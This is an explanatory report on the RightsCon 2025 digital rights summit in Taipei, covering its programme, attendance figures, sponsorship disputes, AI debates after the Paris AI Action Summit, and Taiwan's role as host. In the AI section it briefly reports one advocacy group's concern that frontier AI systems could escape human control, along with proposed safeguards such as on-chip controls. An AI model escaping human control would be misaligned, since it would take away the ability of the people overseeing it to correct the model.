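# RightsCon 2025 in Taipei: programme, host and participation

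## What RightsCon is and what took place in Taipei

RightsCon is a summit on digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy, free expression and assembly as they apply to digital technology. The international non-profit Access Now has run it in most years since 2011. The 13th edition, the first in East Asia, ran in Taipei and online from 24 to 27 February 2025. Most attendees come from civil society, which includes non-governmental organisations, campaigners and community groups. Access Now also brings in governments, companies and academics to take part in the same meetings, an arrangement that people in the field call the multi-stakeholder model.

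In a 2020 transcript on archive.tw, a director of Access Now, which hosts RightsCon, told Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, that more people knew the summit than knew the organisation. Access Now had about 75 staff at the time, who ran a free 24-hour security helpline for activists, lobbied governments on surveillance and data protection, and made small grants.

### From Silicon Valley to Taipei

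The first edition, in 2011, went by the name of the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference. Access Now gives these figures for the editions since then:

| Year | Place | Participants | Sessions | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Silicon Valley | 400+ | – | – |
| 2012 | Rio de Janeiro | 400+ | – | – |
| 2014 | Silicon Valley | 700+ | – | 65 |
| 2015 | Manila | 650+ | – | 40 |
| 2016 | Silicon Valley | 1,100+ | – | 84 |
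| 2017 | Brussels | 1,500+ | – | 105 |
| 2018 | Toronto | 2,500 | – | 118 |
| 2019 | Tunis | 2,750+ | 450+ | 122 |
| 2020 | Online | 7,600+ | 300+ | 158 |
| 2021 | Online | 7,600+ | 300+ | 158 |
| 2022 | Online | 9,300+ | 560+ | 162 |
| 2023 | San José, Costa Rica, and online | 8,332 | 638 | 169 |
| 2025 | Taipei and online | 5,689 | 543 | 154 |

The totals from 2020 onwards include people who joined from home, so they are not comparable with earlier totals. The entries for 2020 and 2021 are also identical, which looks like a copying error. Some editions produced lasting work. Manila in 2015 produced the Manila Principles, a set of civil society guidelines on when internet companies should be held liable for what their users post. At the 2016 edition in Silicon Valley, activists formed #KeepItOn, a coalition against government internet shutdowns that grew to more than 220 organisations.

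Access Now had long wanted to hold an East Asian edition. Its staff visited South Korea and Taiwan in early 2020 to find a host for June 2021, but the summit then ran online for three years. It returned to a physical venue in Costa Rica in 2023, where visa failures kept many Africans away, and Access Now took 2024 off. On a site visit in early 2024, RightsCon director Nikki Gladstone told Tang that the most important thing was to bring in people who are usually missing from such meetings. She also said her team had never met a government that offered so much support, according to a transcript that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) filed under the wrong visitor's name, as *Conversation with Human Rights Foundation*.

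By 3 May 2024, the choice of Taiwan was nearly final. *Meeting with Access Now* (archive.tw, 2024) records the visitors listing those they had already consulted in private: the American, German, Dutch and Canadian governments, several UN agencies, and Google, Meta and Amazon. The call for session proposals was already open, but the public knew only that the summit would be somewhere in East Asia. Regional staff were speaking to some applicants whose plans depended on the location, but most of the people who would fill the programme heard about Taiwan later than the big governments and companies did.

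The public announcement, reposted by APC (the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of internet-rights groups), cited Taiwan's standing as a leading democracy with the freest online environment in Asia, its vibrant civil society, and its experience with large international events as reasons for choosing Taipei. Access Now's (2024) brochure for prospective sponsors put Taiwan's digital transformation, growing tech sector and role as a hub for innovation ahead of its human rights communities. Neither text gives visas as a reason, although visas took up much of the discussion with the ministry. Seher Shafiq of the Mozilla Foundation made that connection in *From Funding Crisis to AI Misuse* (2025), linking the choice of Taipei to the trouble in Costa Rica and the consultations that followed.

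On 20 August 2024 Access Now and MODA signed a Letter of Intent, witnessed by Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun. *Taiwan to host RightsCon in 2025* (2024), from the government outlet Taiwan Today, described it as a memorandum of understanding to organise the event jointly. According to MODA, Cheng expected several ministries to use the summit to present Taiwan's record on AI, data governance and digital democracy, and the deputy minister, Lin Yi-jing, saw the choice of Taipei as recognition of Taiwan's efforts. Access Now wanted the agreement as security for the event. Gladstone later told Justin Hendrix, in *RightsCon Organizers Take Stock of What's Next After Zambia* (2026), that a publicly announced agreement with a ministry had become one of its conditions for hosting, along with a local partner who knows the country. In Taipei that partner was the Open Culture Foundation, a Taiwanese non-profit.

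### How a session gets onto the programme

Anyone can propose a session, and no expertise is required. The 2025 call drew more than 1,800 proposals from 126 countries. According to Access Now's *RightsCon 2025 Call for Proposals* (2024), 53% of proposers identified with the Global Majority, the organisers' term for Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and other regions outside the rich West. Staff first check proposals for quality, and then a Program Committee of outside experts reviews them by category. Under Access Now's *Submission guidelines* for the following edition, a session should be relevant, actionable, original, diverse and participatory. Staff may remove a session that breaks the rules, which include a ban on all-male panels. The final total of 543 sessions suggests that about three in ten proposals were accepted.

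RightsCon has six session formats. A dialogue is an hour-long session with two or three speakers and an audience of 50 to 100. Dialogues drew the most proposals for 2025, with 660, compared with 389 for roundtables. In a roundtable, 15 to 30 people sit around one table and work on a project or problem. Workshops teach a skill or build a resource. Private meetings are for 10 to 20 invited people. Lightning talks and tech demos last under ten minutes each.

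The proposals fell into 18 thematic categories, which also shaped the programme's tracks. The categories included data protection, internet shutdowns, business and human rights, and "Futures, Fictions, and Creativity". "Tactics and Contexts for Activists" drew the most proposals, 172, and "Global Cyber Norms and Encryption" the fewest, 28. This suggests that campaigners use RightsCon to compare methods at least as much as diplomats use it to discuss rules.

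### The four days

The venue was the Taipei International Convention Center. Monday 24 February was mostly for satellite events, longer gatherings that partner organisations ran inside the building for anyone with an in-person ticket. Access Now's *Satellite Events* lists 18 of them. Taiwanese groups held a forum on business and human rights, the Alliance for Vietnam's Democracy brought exiles and activists together, and the non-profit WHAT TO FIX worked on draft principles for how social media companies pay creators. A separate Young Leaders Summit gathered nearly 70 people aged 18 to 30 (Schwartz and Zahine, 2025, *Takeaways from the Young Leaders Summit at RightsCon 2025*). Taiwan's vice president, Hsiao Bi-khim, and Vice Premier Cheng opened the summit. The main programme then ran almost without a break from Tuesday morning to the closing ceremony on Thursday.

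The Community Village, an exhibition of 104 booths, the most in RightsCon's history, occupied two floors of the building. Exhibitors included Amnesty International, the Wikimedia Foundation, the makers of the anonymous browser Tor, and the VPN companies NordVPN and Surfshark. Other events took place across the city. The civic-tech community g0v ran a hackathon on the Saturday before the conference, the human rights commissions of Taiwan and the Philippines held a joint workshop at a hotel, and a German group hosted a midnight watch party at a bar for Germany's federal election that weekend.

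During the week, the Palestinian organisation 7amleh launched #ReconnectGaza, a campaign to rebuild Gaza's telecommunications network. An assembly of privacy regulators also gave its first Privacy and Human Rights Award to two advocacy groups, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the 5Rights Foundation.

Governments also held their own meetings. A "conclave" of cyber ambassadors and digital diplomats drew representatives from Taiwan and eleven other places, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ghana. Regulators from Brazil, Moldova, the Philippines and Australia met civil society groups to discuss enforcement across borders. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinate on internet freedom, met alongside the conference. Its *FOC Engagements at the 2025 Rightscon Summit* lists undersea cables, disinformation and shrinking civic space among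 the topics of its dialogue with outsiders. MODA said Taiwanese agencies would take part in more than 20 sessions, closed meetings and side events, and would meet Microsoft and Google, among others.

### Who came, by the organisers' count

In its outcomes report, Access Now counted 5,689 participants from 154 countries, 3,249 in person and 2,440 online. Online attendance was less than half that of 2023 and far below the 7,000 that the organisers and MODA had forecast. In-person attendance was 13% higher than in Costa Rica, and Access Now calls it a record.

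These are the organisers' own figures, and the in-person number counts registrations. On the opening day, Access Now's East Asia researcher said more than 2,800 people had arrived in Taiwan, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan Hosts Global Digital Rights Conference, Showcasing Commitment to Freedom and Democracy*. Later arrivals and local attendees could account for some of the gap. The attendance record is also slightly uncertain. Taipei's figure is higher than the 2,750 or so that Access Now publishes for Tunis in 2019, but in the May 2024 meeting one of its staff remembered 3,500 to 3,700 people at Tunis. The Taipei conference was still very large, with somewhere around 3,000 people attending in person.

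Civil society made up 56.1% of participants, academia 11.0%, the private sector 7.4%, the media 5.4% and governments 4.9%. Philanthropic funders and intergovernmental bodies made up a little over 3% each, and the creative sector and "other" made up the rest. Those shares amount to roughly 3,200 people from civil society, 420 from companies and 280 from governments.

### The argument over companies and states

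Company and state representatives were each a small minority of participants in Taipei, but their presence still caused friction. Access Now reports that participants, whom it does not name, asked who should be given a platform, what responsibilities different actors have in such a space, and how people with very unequal power can talk productively.

*A Dispatch from RightsCon* (2025), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes civil society as "furious at Big Tech", chiefly over what participants saw as tech leaders' opportunistic alliance with the Trump administration. Shafiq, another attendee, described a panel on "tech giants and genocide" whose members included Nadim Nashif of 7amleh and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. The panellists agreed that none of the big platforms systematically promotes human rights. Before the summit, APC had warned that the interests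 of big tech and authoritarian regimes may be disrupting multi-stakeholder processes, but it was referring to UN negotiations on internet governance. Nandini of the Global Digital Justice Forum, the bluntest named critic of corporate dominance in the multi-stakeholder model, was also discussing a UN event when interviewed for Bot Populi's *Claiming the zone of productive discomfort*. APC and Shafiq object to what companies do, but neither asks Access Now to exclude them.

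There is a decent case for letting technology companies attend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, used a panel in Taipei to confront Microsoft representatives with an Associated Press report on the company's services to the Israeli military. It also challenged British officials over their pressure on Apple to open up encrypted data. In *RightsCon Was Canceled, But There Was Still A Lot To Learn*, Nighat Dad, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, later called RightsCon one of the few remaining conferences where tech leaders directly face the communities their systems affect. NYU Stern's centre worried that some of the criticism was sweeping enough to drive away sympathetic company staff. It is less clear what the confrontations achieve, since Microsoft promised EFF that it would look into the allegation, which is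 an easy promise for a company to make.

Access Now offered four sponsorship tiers for 2025, from $25,000 to $250,000. All sponsors got free tickets and some visibility, and those in the higher tiers also got dedicated rooms for private meetings. Access Now's sponsor page displays the logos of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix, Cisco and Airbnb alongside those of the Swedish aid agency Sida and the governments of Canada and the Netherlands. The page lists no years or amounts, so readers cannot tell from it who paid for the Taipei event.

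Access Now's *RightsCon Funding Policy* guarantees sponsors no speaking role or programme slot, and the organisers refuse money that would endanger participants or the programme's independence. Part of the funding pays for activists' travel and free tickets. Companies can still propose sessions like anyone else, and Meta hosted a workshop in Taipei. However, much of RightsCon happens outside the programme, and the policy does not address companies paying for private rooms, which give them easier access to the people they want to talk to.

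After the summit, Access Now said it would consult its community more deeply but keep the model as a framework to "examine, challenge, and refine". The commercial terms barely changed. Access Now's *RightsCon 2026 Sponsor Pack* (2025), issued that October, still offered higher-level sponsors private meeting rooms and introductions to "participants of interest".

### Too big to navigate

In Access Now's survey after the summit, which hundreds of people answered, 28% found the size of the programme overwhelming. The organisers had already cut the number of sessions by nearly 15%, from 638 to 543. They had announced a "back to basics" approach in Access Now's *The RightsCon 2025 Call for Proposals is now open!* (2024) because of feedback from Costa Rica, rising costs and a stretched team. Participants also wanted room for urgent matters that arise after the call for proposals closes, eight months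 before the event. In Taipei, the organisers made some room by adding two emergency sessions on the funding crisis.

For 2026, Access Now promised fewer online sessions and more open, less structured formats, and it limited lightning talks and tech demos to in-person participants. That edition never took place, but Gladstone said its programme had more than 550 sessions, slightly more than Taipei's. The organisers have known for years that the programme's size is a problem. In 2020 Gladstone joked to Tang that everyone calls it too big and then submits 1,300 proposals. RightsCon will always find it hard to turn proposals down because it draws its legitimacy from an open call and wants to hear from people whom other conferences leave out.

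People disagree more sharply about other aspects of the Taipei summit. One is whether it added anything to AI governance, two weeks after governments had met on the subject at the Paris AI Action Summit. Another is what it meant to hold the event in Taiwan, which looked different after the 2026 edition in Zambia collapsed over Taiwanese participants. A third is who could get to Taipei at all, despite the work on visas.

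## Artificial intelligence at the summit, two weeks after Paris

### What governments agreed in Paris

France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from over 100 countries. Earlier summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 had concentrated on the safety of advanced AI. The Paris summit also covered jobs, energy, access and economic growth.

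The main outcome was a non-binding Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 signatory countries, among them China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories want AI to be open, transparent, safe and sustainable, and want to avoid market concentration. Founding members launched a platform to support "public interest AI" with data, computing and finance. Participants also reaffirmed a promise from the UN's Global Digital Compact to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. The statement has one short paragraph on safety, which praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there.

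The United States and Britain did not sign the summit declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship", as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and too soft on national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the refusal as a possible defence of the Bletchley safety legacy. Faisal Lalani, one of three experts in New America's *An Inside Look into the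 Paris AI Summit* (2025), instead suspected that Britain feared losing American engagement with its AI institutes. Downing Street denied following Washington. Its stated reasons fit RUSI's reading better, but it would be unlikely to admit following Washington if it had.

The investment announcements got more attention than the statement. President Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment in France, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion across Europe. Both promised to cut red tape, although Macron said that without some rules, people would reject AI as unreliable.

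ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) disputes two assumptions behind this turn, that AI is inherently good and that regulation hinders innovation. The free-expression group called the summit statement's human rights language weak and generic. It also said the summit focused on private uses of AI and neglected public ones. Some of the most serious risks arise when police, welfare offices and migration authorities use these systems on people who cannot choose to deal with someone else.

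TEDIC, a digital rights group from Paraguay whose director attended, also objected to the process. According to TEDIC's *AI Action Summit*, governments drafted the statement without consulting civil society or academia, and large technology companies dominated the few panels on rights. TEDIC also complained that Latin America was largely absent. The official list of signatories strengthens that complaint, since the only Latin American and Caribbean countries on it are Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay. TEDIC's own list for the region is longer and includes Colombia, Peru and Argentina.

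Access Now agreed with most of this. In *AI Action Summit*, it regretted that few civil society groups were invited, especially from the Global Majority, and found the statement "devoid of tangible action", but it welcomed Current AI, a new funding initiative for public interest AI.

The rights groups wanted more attention at the Paris summit to people whom existing AI systems already harm, while other critics wanted more attention to the safety of the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Lalani was more hopeful than either group, and was pleasantly surprised that so many countries signed given that the United States refused.

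### The follow-up meeting in Taipei

An "AI Action Summit Post-Action Convening" took place in Taipei two weeks after the Paris summit. RightsCon's *rc25 outcomes report* (2025) lists it among "government-led initiatives" and describes it as expanding on the discussions in France. The report does not give the host, guest list or conclusions, and the meeting is not in the session list RightsCon published beforehand.

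According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs in *RightsCon 2025 Successfully Concludes in Taipei* (2025), Taiwan took part in follow-up discussions on Paris, held exchanges with the French government and the European Parliament during the week, and received invitations to four high-level closed-door meetings on AI and cybersecurity. For Taiwan, which is not on the list of signatories, taking part in such a meeting was valuable in itself.

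France is the obvious candidate for host, and it had a motive. Wu's *France charts new AI alliances as US rejects regulation* quotes Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs, as saying that the new American position meant "we need to look for new coalitions". But no available account confirms that France ran the meeting, and no public English-language record of its conclusions has turned up. This lack of information is awkward for a summit whose organisers had just criticised Paris for keeping civil society out. Some activists may well have attended, but outsiders cannot check who they were or whether they changed anything.

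### Rights law and a seat at the table

The rights groups base their case on existing law. Most states have accepted human rights treaties, so they do not need to wait for a new AI agreement that the United States would refuse to sign. Access Now points out that several UN General Assembly resolutions in the 18 months before Paris had applied human rights law to the whole life cycle of AI systems and ruled out systems that cannot comply with it. The Paris summit was a step back from those resolutions.

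The argument for including civil society is that advocacy groups may be the only people at the meeting who have met those harmed by AI. Ministries hear from companies, which hear from their customers, but someone whom a welfare algorithm has wrongly cut off from benefits is often neither a customer nor a lobbyist.

Two gatherings in Taipei addressed this position directly. The Freedom Online Coalition's task force on AI and human rights met alongside the summit, but the coalition's record of the meeting does not include what members discussed. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) hosted a panel on civil society participation in AI policymaking in Asia and in Latin America, a region TEDIC had found thinly represented in Paris. No published account of the panel's arguments has surfaced.

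The human rights commissions of Taiwan and the Philippines held a joint workshop on threats from AI and digital security. Such commissions are natural allies for this approach because they are official bodies whose job is to hold their own governments to rights standards.

The principle's weakness is that human rights treaties bind states, while companies build most of the AI systems. To close this gap, Amnesty International's *Amnesty calls for robust protection of human rights in the digital age* (2025), issued for the summit, proposes laws that would oblige technology companies to identify and address human rights harms across their global operations, including harms from their algorithms and business models. Such laws would give the principle some force, but they need governments willing to regulate, and the mood in Paris had just been against regulation. Civil society groups can also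 take part in discussions but have no vote on the outcome.

### Who owns the infrastructure

Another group in Taipei saw ownership as the central problem. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung hosted a panel called "Public AI as an infrastructure", which its project reframe[Tech] (2025) later summarised. Felix Sieker moderated, and the speakers were his colleague Teresa Staiger, Isabel Hou of the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation, Antonio Zappulla of the Thomson Reuters Foundation and Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, which works on digital commons.

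Their argument covers data, computing power and models, the layers that an AI system depends on. A handful of companies, such as Google, Meta and OpenAI, control the best models and the infrastructure under them. Schools and newsrooms that want to use AI must therefore accept what those companies offer, and regulators can only correct the results afterwards. Public AI would mean models and infrastructure that are open to inspection, accessible to everyone and accountable to the public. Tarkowski identified computing power as a major bottleneck. Hou described how Taiwan is training an AI workforce, which public systems would need to get built, and Zappulla described efforts to teach journalists enough about AI to question companies' claims.

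The panel noted a paradox: companies train their models on public datasets but then use them in very non-public ways. Opening up more data could therefore strengthen the firms that public AI is meant to counterbalance. Staiger proposed "responsible public data commons", meaning curated, high-quality collections that represent different parts of the world. "Responsible" would have to include conditions on use, because the paradox would otherwise remain. The published summary also leaves open who would pay for the computing power.

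This position was the closest of those in Taipei to the Paris statement, whose signatories had endorsed public interest AI and warned against market concentration. It also had the clearest influence on the organisers, who warn in their summary of the AI discussions that a few dominant companies' control of infrastructure threatens technological sovereignty and encourages "digital colonialism".

Related sessions covered environmental harms that a change of owner would not remove. At one facilitated by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, speakers discussed the minerals, water and energy that AI consumes and the electronic waste it leaves. Diego Marin of the European Environmental Bureau suggested "digital product passports", which would disclose an AI model's environmental footprint. Timnit Gebru argued that organised workers inside technology companies could force changes. According to reframe[Tech]'s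 account, employees have already influenced company policies on AI ethics in this way.

### Testing, whistleblowers and chips

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group with a booth in Taipei, worried instead about frontier AI, the most capable systems, and what might happen if they escaped human control or malicious people obtained them. Its *Reflections from Taiwan* (2025) argues for safety tests before companies deploy such models, legal protection for employees who report dangers, and controls built into the chips.

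The case for controlling chips is that code is easy to copy and hard to track, while training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, about 90% of which come from Taiwan. The Center suggested that chips could report their location, so that authorities notice when somebody smuggles them past export controls. Manufacturers could also build in a licence, so that a chip stops working unless someone renews it. Either mechanism would give governments some control over dangerous projects without relying on developers' honesty. The Center concedes that chip designers still have to develop much of this technology and that companies have little commercial reason to do so, so it wants the US government to fund the research.

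RightsCon was an odd place to promote on-chip controls, because many participants spend their working lives fighting devices that report people's whereabouts and governments that switch off networks. A data-centre chip differs from a dissident's phone, but the same questions arise about who controls it and what stops them from abusing that power. On-chip controls would also give more power to a few governments and manufacturers, which is close to what the public AI panel was worried about.

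Whistleblower protection had much broader appeal. The Center reported strong support for it among the people it spoke to, though they were visitors to its own booth and not a random sample. Access Now also co-hosted a workshop on whistleblowing in military technology, and the non-profit Blueprint for Free Speech held a session on why whistleblowers matter to AI safety. Reframe[Tech] praised a Californian law that protects workers who speak about discrimination and harassment even after signing non-disclosure agreements. People who disagree about whether the main danger is a biased welfare system or a frontier model that escapes human control can still agree that employees should be free to report problems they see.

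### "Odd Coupling: Should regulators partner with AI?"

The Center's representative joined one panel with officials who might have to apply such ideas. The office of Bermuda's Privacy Commissioner, Alexander White, hosted "Odd Coupling: Should regulators partner with AI?", which RightsCon listed as an online dialogue in the data protection track. Speakers included White; Lorraine Finlay, Australia's Human Rights Commissioner; Beatriz de Anchorena, director of Argentina's Agency of Access to Public Information; and Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser. The Center places Zenner at the European Commission, but this appears to be a mistake, since he is known as head of office to a member of the European Parliament.

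The question was whether regulators of AI and data should use AI in their own work. A machine learning system could help a small privacy office with a dozen staff and thousands of complaints, for example, by scoring how serious each complaint seems and listing the worst first.

The difficulty is explainability, because developers do not write such a system's rules by hand. They show it many past cases, and it adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs match those cases. The numbers produce the score but do not give a reason that a person could read. Suppose the system has learned to rank complaints in fluent English above those in broken English because past staff did the same. The ranking would look orderly, and the office might never notice the bias. According to the Center's account, people who cannot see how a system reaches its outputs have limited means of knowing when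 it malfunctions.

This is worse for a regulator than for most users, because a human rights commission that wrongly dismisses a complaint may close off someone's only route to redress. It also weakens its own standing to demand explanations from the companies it oversees.

As safeguards, the Center's account proposes that regulators give people a proper channel to contest any decision in which AI played a part, and that they prioritize interpretable systems, whose workings a person can follow. In the imaginary privacy office, an interpretable system might be a short list of published criteria with a fixed weight for each.

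The safeguards depend on each other. A right to contest is of little use to someone who never learns that a machine ranked their complaint, or who cannot find out why. An interpretable system makes the reasons available, but someone still has to hear the appeal. A simple, interpretable scoring rule may also miss things in a long written complaint that a more complex model would catch. An office could reasonably use an opaque model to suggest cases for urgent attention, but not to dismiss any.

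The only detailed account of the panel comes from a participating organisation with its own agenda. The account leaves out which commissioners agreed with the safeguards and whether any of their offices has adopted them.

### How much of the programme was about AI

RightsCon's outcomes report lists AI as one of five key takeaways, alongside warfare and platform accountability. At the opening, Access Now's executive director, Alejandro Mayoral Baños, counted AI "innovation at all costs" among the forms of digital colonisation, according to Cultural Survival. However, AI was not among the programme's three largest categories, which were tactics for activists, content governance, and governance, politics and elections.

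The pre-summit list has about 546 sessions. The track on AI and emerging technologies has 22 of them (4%), making it one of the smallest of the 18 tracks. Five of the 22 deal with subjects other than AI, such as neurotechnology, blockchain and outer space.

The AI track is a poor measure of how much of the programme dealt with AI, because RightsCon's guidance to proposers reserves it for sessions that focus on the technology itself. A session on AI and content moderation belongs under content governance, and one on military AI belongs under conflict. About 74 session titles across all tracks mention AI, or roughly one in seven. Their subjects include a Tainan city council chatbot, AI's effects on sex workers' labour rights, hate speech detection in mixed Indian languages, and "resurrections" of the dead. Eleven of these sessions are in the governance, politics and elections track, more than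 in any other track except the AI one.

AI was a common subject in Taipei, but mostly for its effects on elections, work, war or speech. Very few sessions treated the technology as a danger in its own right. Two have "AI safety" in their titles, the Blueprint for Free Speech session and a dialogue by the think tank Chatham House called "Is truly global alignment on AI safety possible?" No title mentions catastrophic or existential risk. Titles are a crude guide to what people said, and the Center for AI Policy did raise catastrophic risk in its own writing about the week. Still, little on the Taipei programme addressed the Future of Life Institute's complaint about Paris.

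RightsCon in Taipei included more of the people whom TEDIC and Access Now had found missing in Paris. Reframe[Tech] welcomed the presence of experts from the Global Majority, saying that European and American debates on AI too often ignore their views.

### What came afterwards

At RightsCon 2018 in Toronto, Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. The 2025 outcomes report lists no comparable text on AI, so any influence from Taipei would have to appear in other people's work.

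The best candidate is the Freedom Online Coalition's Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, which updates one from 2020. The Coalition presented it in June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, with officials from Estonia, the Netherlands and Germany among the panellists, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action*. Zach Lampell of ICNL opened the session, according to the transcript, Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025). ICNL had hosted the Taipei panel on AI policymaking, and the Coalition's AI task force had met in Taipei four months earlier.

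That evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. The Coalition's account of its week in Taipei mentions feedback on draft principles for digital public infrastructure and a consultation on principles for donors, but no draft statement on AI. The task force may have worked on one there, but it would also have had other chances between February and June. The statement has been public since June and, like the Paris one, relies on governments to act voluntarily.

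The Coalition used Taipei more visibly to prepare for WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. Members and outsiders simulated a negotiation over the review's final document, arguing over digital sovereignty and human rights. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Governance & Multistakeholder Cooperation for WSIS+20* summarises a session on AI ethics and information integrity that the Coalition later organised as part of the real review. But the Taipei exercise was practice for the negotiations in general, and there is no sign that it shaped the Coalition's position on AI.

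In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the two bodies that governments had endorsed in Paris, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and the Dialogue had met by July 2026. On 8 July, 180 practitioners, policymakers and advocates gathered at the UN's Geneva headquarters to discuss, among other things, how to establish human rights priorities in global AI governance after the Dialogue. They also launched a project by the UN human rights office and BSR, a responsible-business consultancy, on building human rights checks into the design of AI products, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

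BSR had hosted a session in Taipei on almost the same subject, the human rights duties of companies that develop and deploy technology. But BSR regularly advises companies on such duties, and it would probably have gone to Geneva anyway.

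## What it meant to hold the summit in Taiwan

Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency, but the People's Republic of China claims it as part of its territory. Beijing wants other governments to follow its "one-China principle" and treat Taiwan as a Chinese region. Only 12 countries had formal diplomatic ties with Taiwan in May 2026, according to Lingua Sinica's *China's Long Arm in Lusaka*. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, and Chinese objections keep its representatives out of many international meetings. Its advanced chip factories still make it very important to the world economy.

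Taiwanese officials have found ways to work around this isolation. Audrey Tang told Access Now's team in early 2024 that Taiwan has written the UN's human rights covenants into domestic law and invites UN experts to come as individuals and review its record. Tang added that Taiwan's parliament was much happier to fly foreigners in than to fly officials out, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript. RightsCon suited this approach because a foreign non-profit issued the invitations, so foreign officials could attend without implying that their governments recognised Taiwan as a state.

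### A showcase for the government

Vice President Hsiao and Vice Premier Cheng opened the summit, and Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung spoke to 130 guests at a dinner that Access Now hosted on 25 February. Lin described Taiwan as a leader in technological innovation and "a beacon for democracy", according to Taiwan NGO (2025). Alejandro Mayoral Baños of Access Now thanked the government for its generous support and said the summit could not have taken place in Taiwan without it.

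Tang had told Access Now that ministries cite international freedom rankings because the rankings are "part of our identity now", and that people care if Taiwan drops even one point. There is no reason to doubt that officials mean this, but good rankings also help them because Taiwan's case for foreign support depends partly on being visibly different from China.

Many visitors arrived with a similar picture. On the eve of the summit, Hendrix (2025), in *Digital Rights Activists in Taiwan Driven by Memory and Threat of Authoritarianism*, told three Taiwanese activists that outsiders think of Taiwan as being at the top of the charts for democracy and internet freedom. One of the three, Liu I-Chen of ARTICLE 19, gave some support for the favourable view. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counts 2.4 million cyberattacks a day, and the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy worldwide, had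 rated Taiwan the country most affected by disinformation for 11 years running. Governments facing threats on that scale tend to restrict freedoms, Liu said, whereas Taiwan has relied heavily on volunteers, coders and fact-checking alliances outside the state. (The daily count presumably includes a great many failed attempts, so it is a better guide to hostility than to damage.)

It is harder to say whether other countries could copy this. Global Taiwan Institute (2026) found that few researchers had examined how the newer Taiwanese groups that resist Chinese interference work, which leaves foreigners with little to emulate. These groups have drawn on civic-minded software engineers, a series of broad social movements and, in recent years, Western funding, some of it American. A country without a recent history of mass protest would struggle to reproduce the first two, and the US aid freeze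 made American money much less dependable.

### Why Taiwanese activists disliked the "role model" label

Grace Huang of the Judicial Reform Foundation, a group of lawyers who work for free, was happy that RightsCon had come to Taiwan but worried about how visitors would see it. In the interview with Hendrix, Huang said the government polishes an image of Taiwan as almost a role model for democracy, and that this image stifles progress at home. Huang said civil society does most of the work of widening freedom, while the government often takes the credit and pushes back against the people doing that work.

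Huang, who has worked on international indexes, also distrusts the rankings. China's score on some of them reached zero perhaps ten years ago and cannot fall further even if conditions worsen. Huang argues that countries such as Taiwan then look better by comparison even as their own freedoms shrink. This would inflate Taiwan's score only if scorers grade countries against each other. If they use a fixed checklist, a decline in Taiwan should lower its score whatever happens in China. But Huang is right that a high rank is a poor guide to whether a country is becoming more or less free.

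In February 2025 Taiwan had no independent data protection authority, only a preparatory office. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights and other groups had gone to court over the reuse of patients' national health insurance records, arguing that patients should be able to give informed consent and to opt out. In 2022 the Constitutional Court gave the government until August 2025 to fix the law. Kuan-Ju Chou of the association complained that the drafts were still inside the ministries six months before the deadline. The government missed the deadline, but in October 2025 the legislature amended the Personal Data Protection Act to provide for an independent commission.

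Chou's example shows that the story of resistance to China leaves out the state's own use of its citizens' data. When the association asks about data protection, officials tend to answer that their cybersecurity is excellent. That answer addresses hacking, but the association wants to know what the state itself may do with people's medical records. A government can be very good at keeping Chinese intruders out while giving its own citizens little say over how it uses their records.

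The Open Culture Foundation, Access Now's local partner for the summit, similarly criticised the digital ministry, Access Now's government partner. A member of the foundation told Prokscha (2025) that the ministry was at first very open to consultation but sees its job as promoting "digital development, not necessarily digital rights". The foundation gets invited to some meetings, but its feedback seldom changes policy.

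Taiwanese critics want different things from the state. Huang is wary of any state-led approach, even to protect children, because nobody then checks the state. The cybersecurity experts Liu had interviewed for ARTICLE 19, by contrast, were frustrated that the government did not coordinate the response to Chinese attacks more actively. Officials can reply that a more active government would soon be policing speech. Liu thought officials could take modest steps without going that far. Liu also rejected the idea of Taiwan as the world's only best practice.

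### Digital authoritarianism, Chinese and otherwise

Liu's interviews contributed to ARTICLE 19's *Cybersecurity with Chinese Characteristic* (2025), a report on digital governance in the Indo-Pacific that presents Taiwan as the alternative to China. Liu told Hendrix that in China the party and state control digital policy and can treat almost anything as a matter of national security. In Taiwan, Liu said, volunteers build tools at hackathons, and the government has adopted the practice, with the presidential office now running its own hackathons.

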